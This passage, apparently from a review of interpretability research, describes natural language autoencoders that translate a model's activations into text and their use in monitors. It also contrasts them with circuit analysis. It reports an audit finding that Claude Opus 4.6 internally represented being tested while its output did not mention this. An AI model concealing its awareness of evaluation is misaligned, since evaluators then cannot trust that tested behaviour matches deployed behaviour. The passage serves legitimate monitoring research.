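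Tools that translate a model's internal state into text are more promising for this purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used this method and revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in its monitors, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A description of the residual stream may also show that the model predicts " Jordan" next, but it does not show which heads put that information there, which is what circuit analysis investigates.

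*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with the change of direction. It argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on inside the model. It cites recent progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, including its author's own work on training networks with sparse connections.
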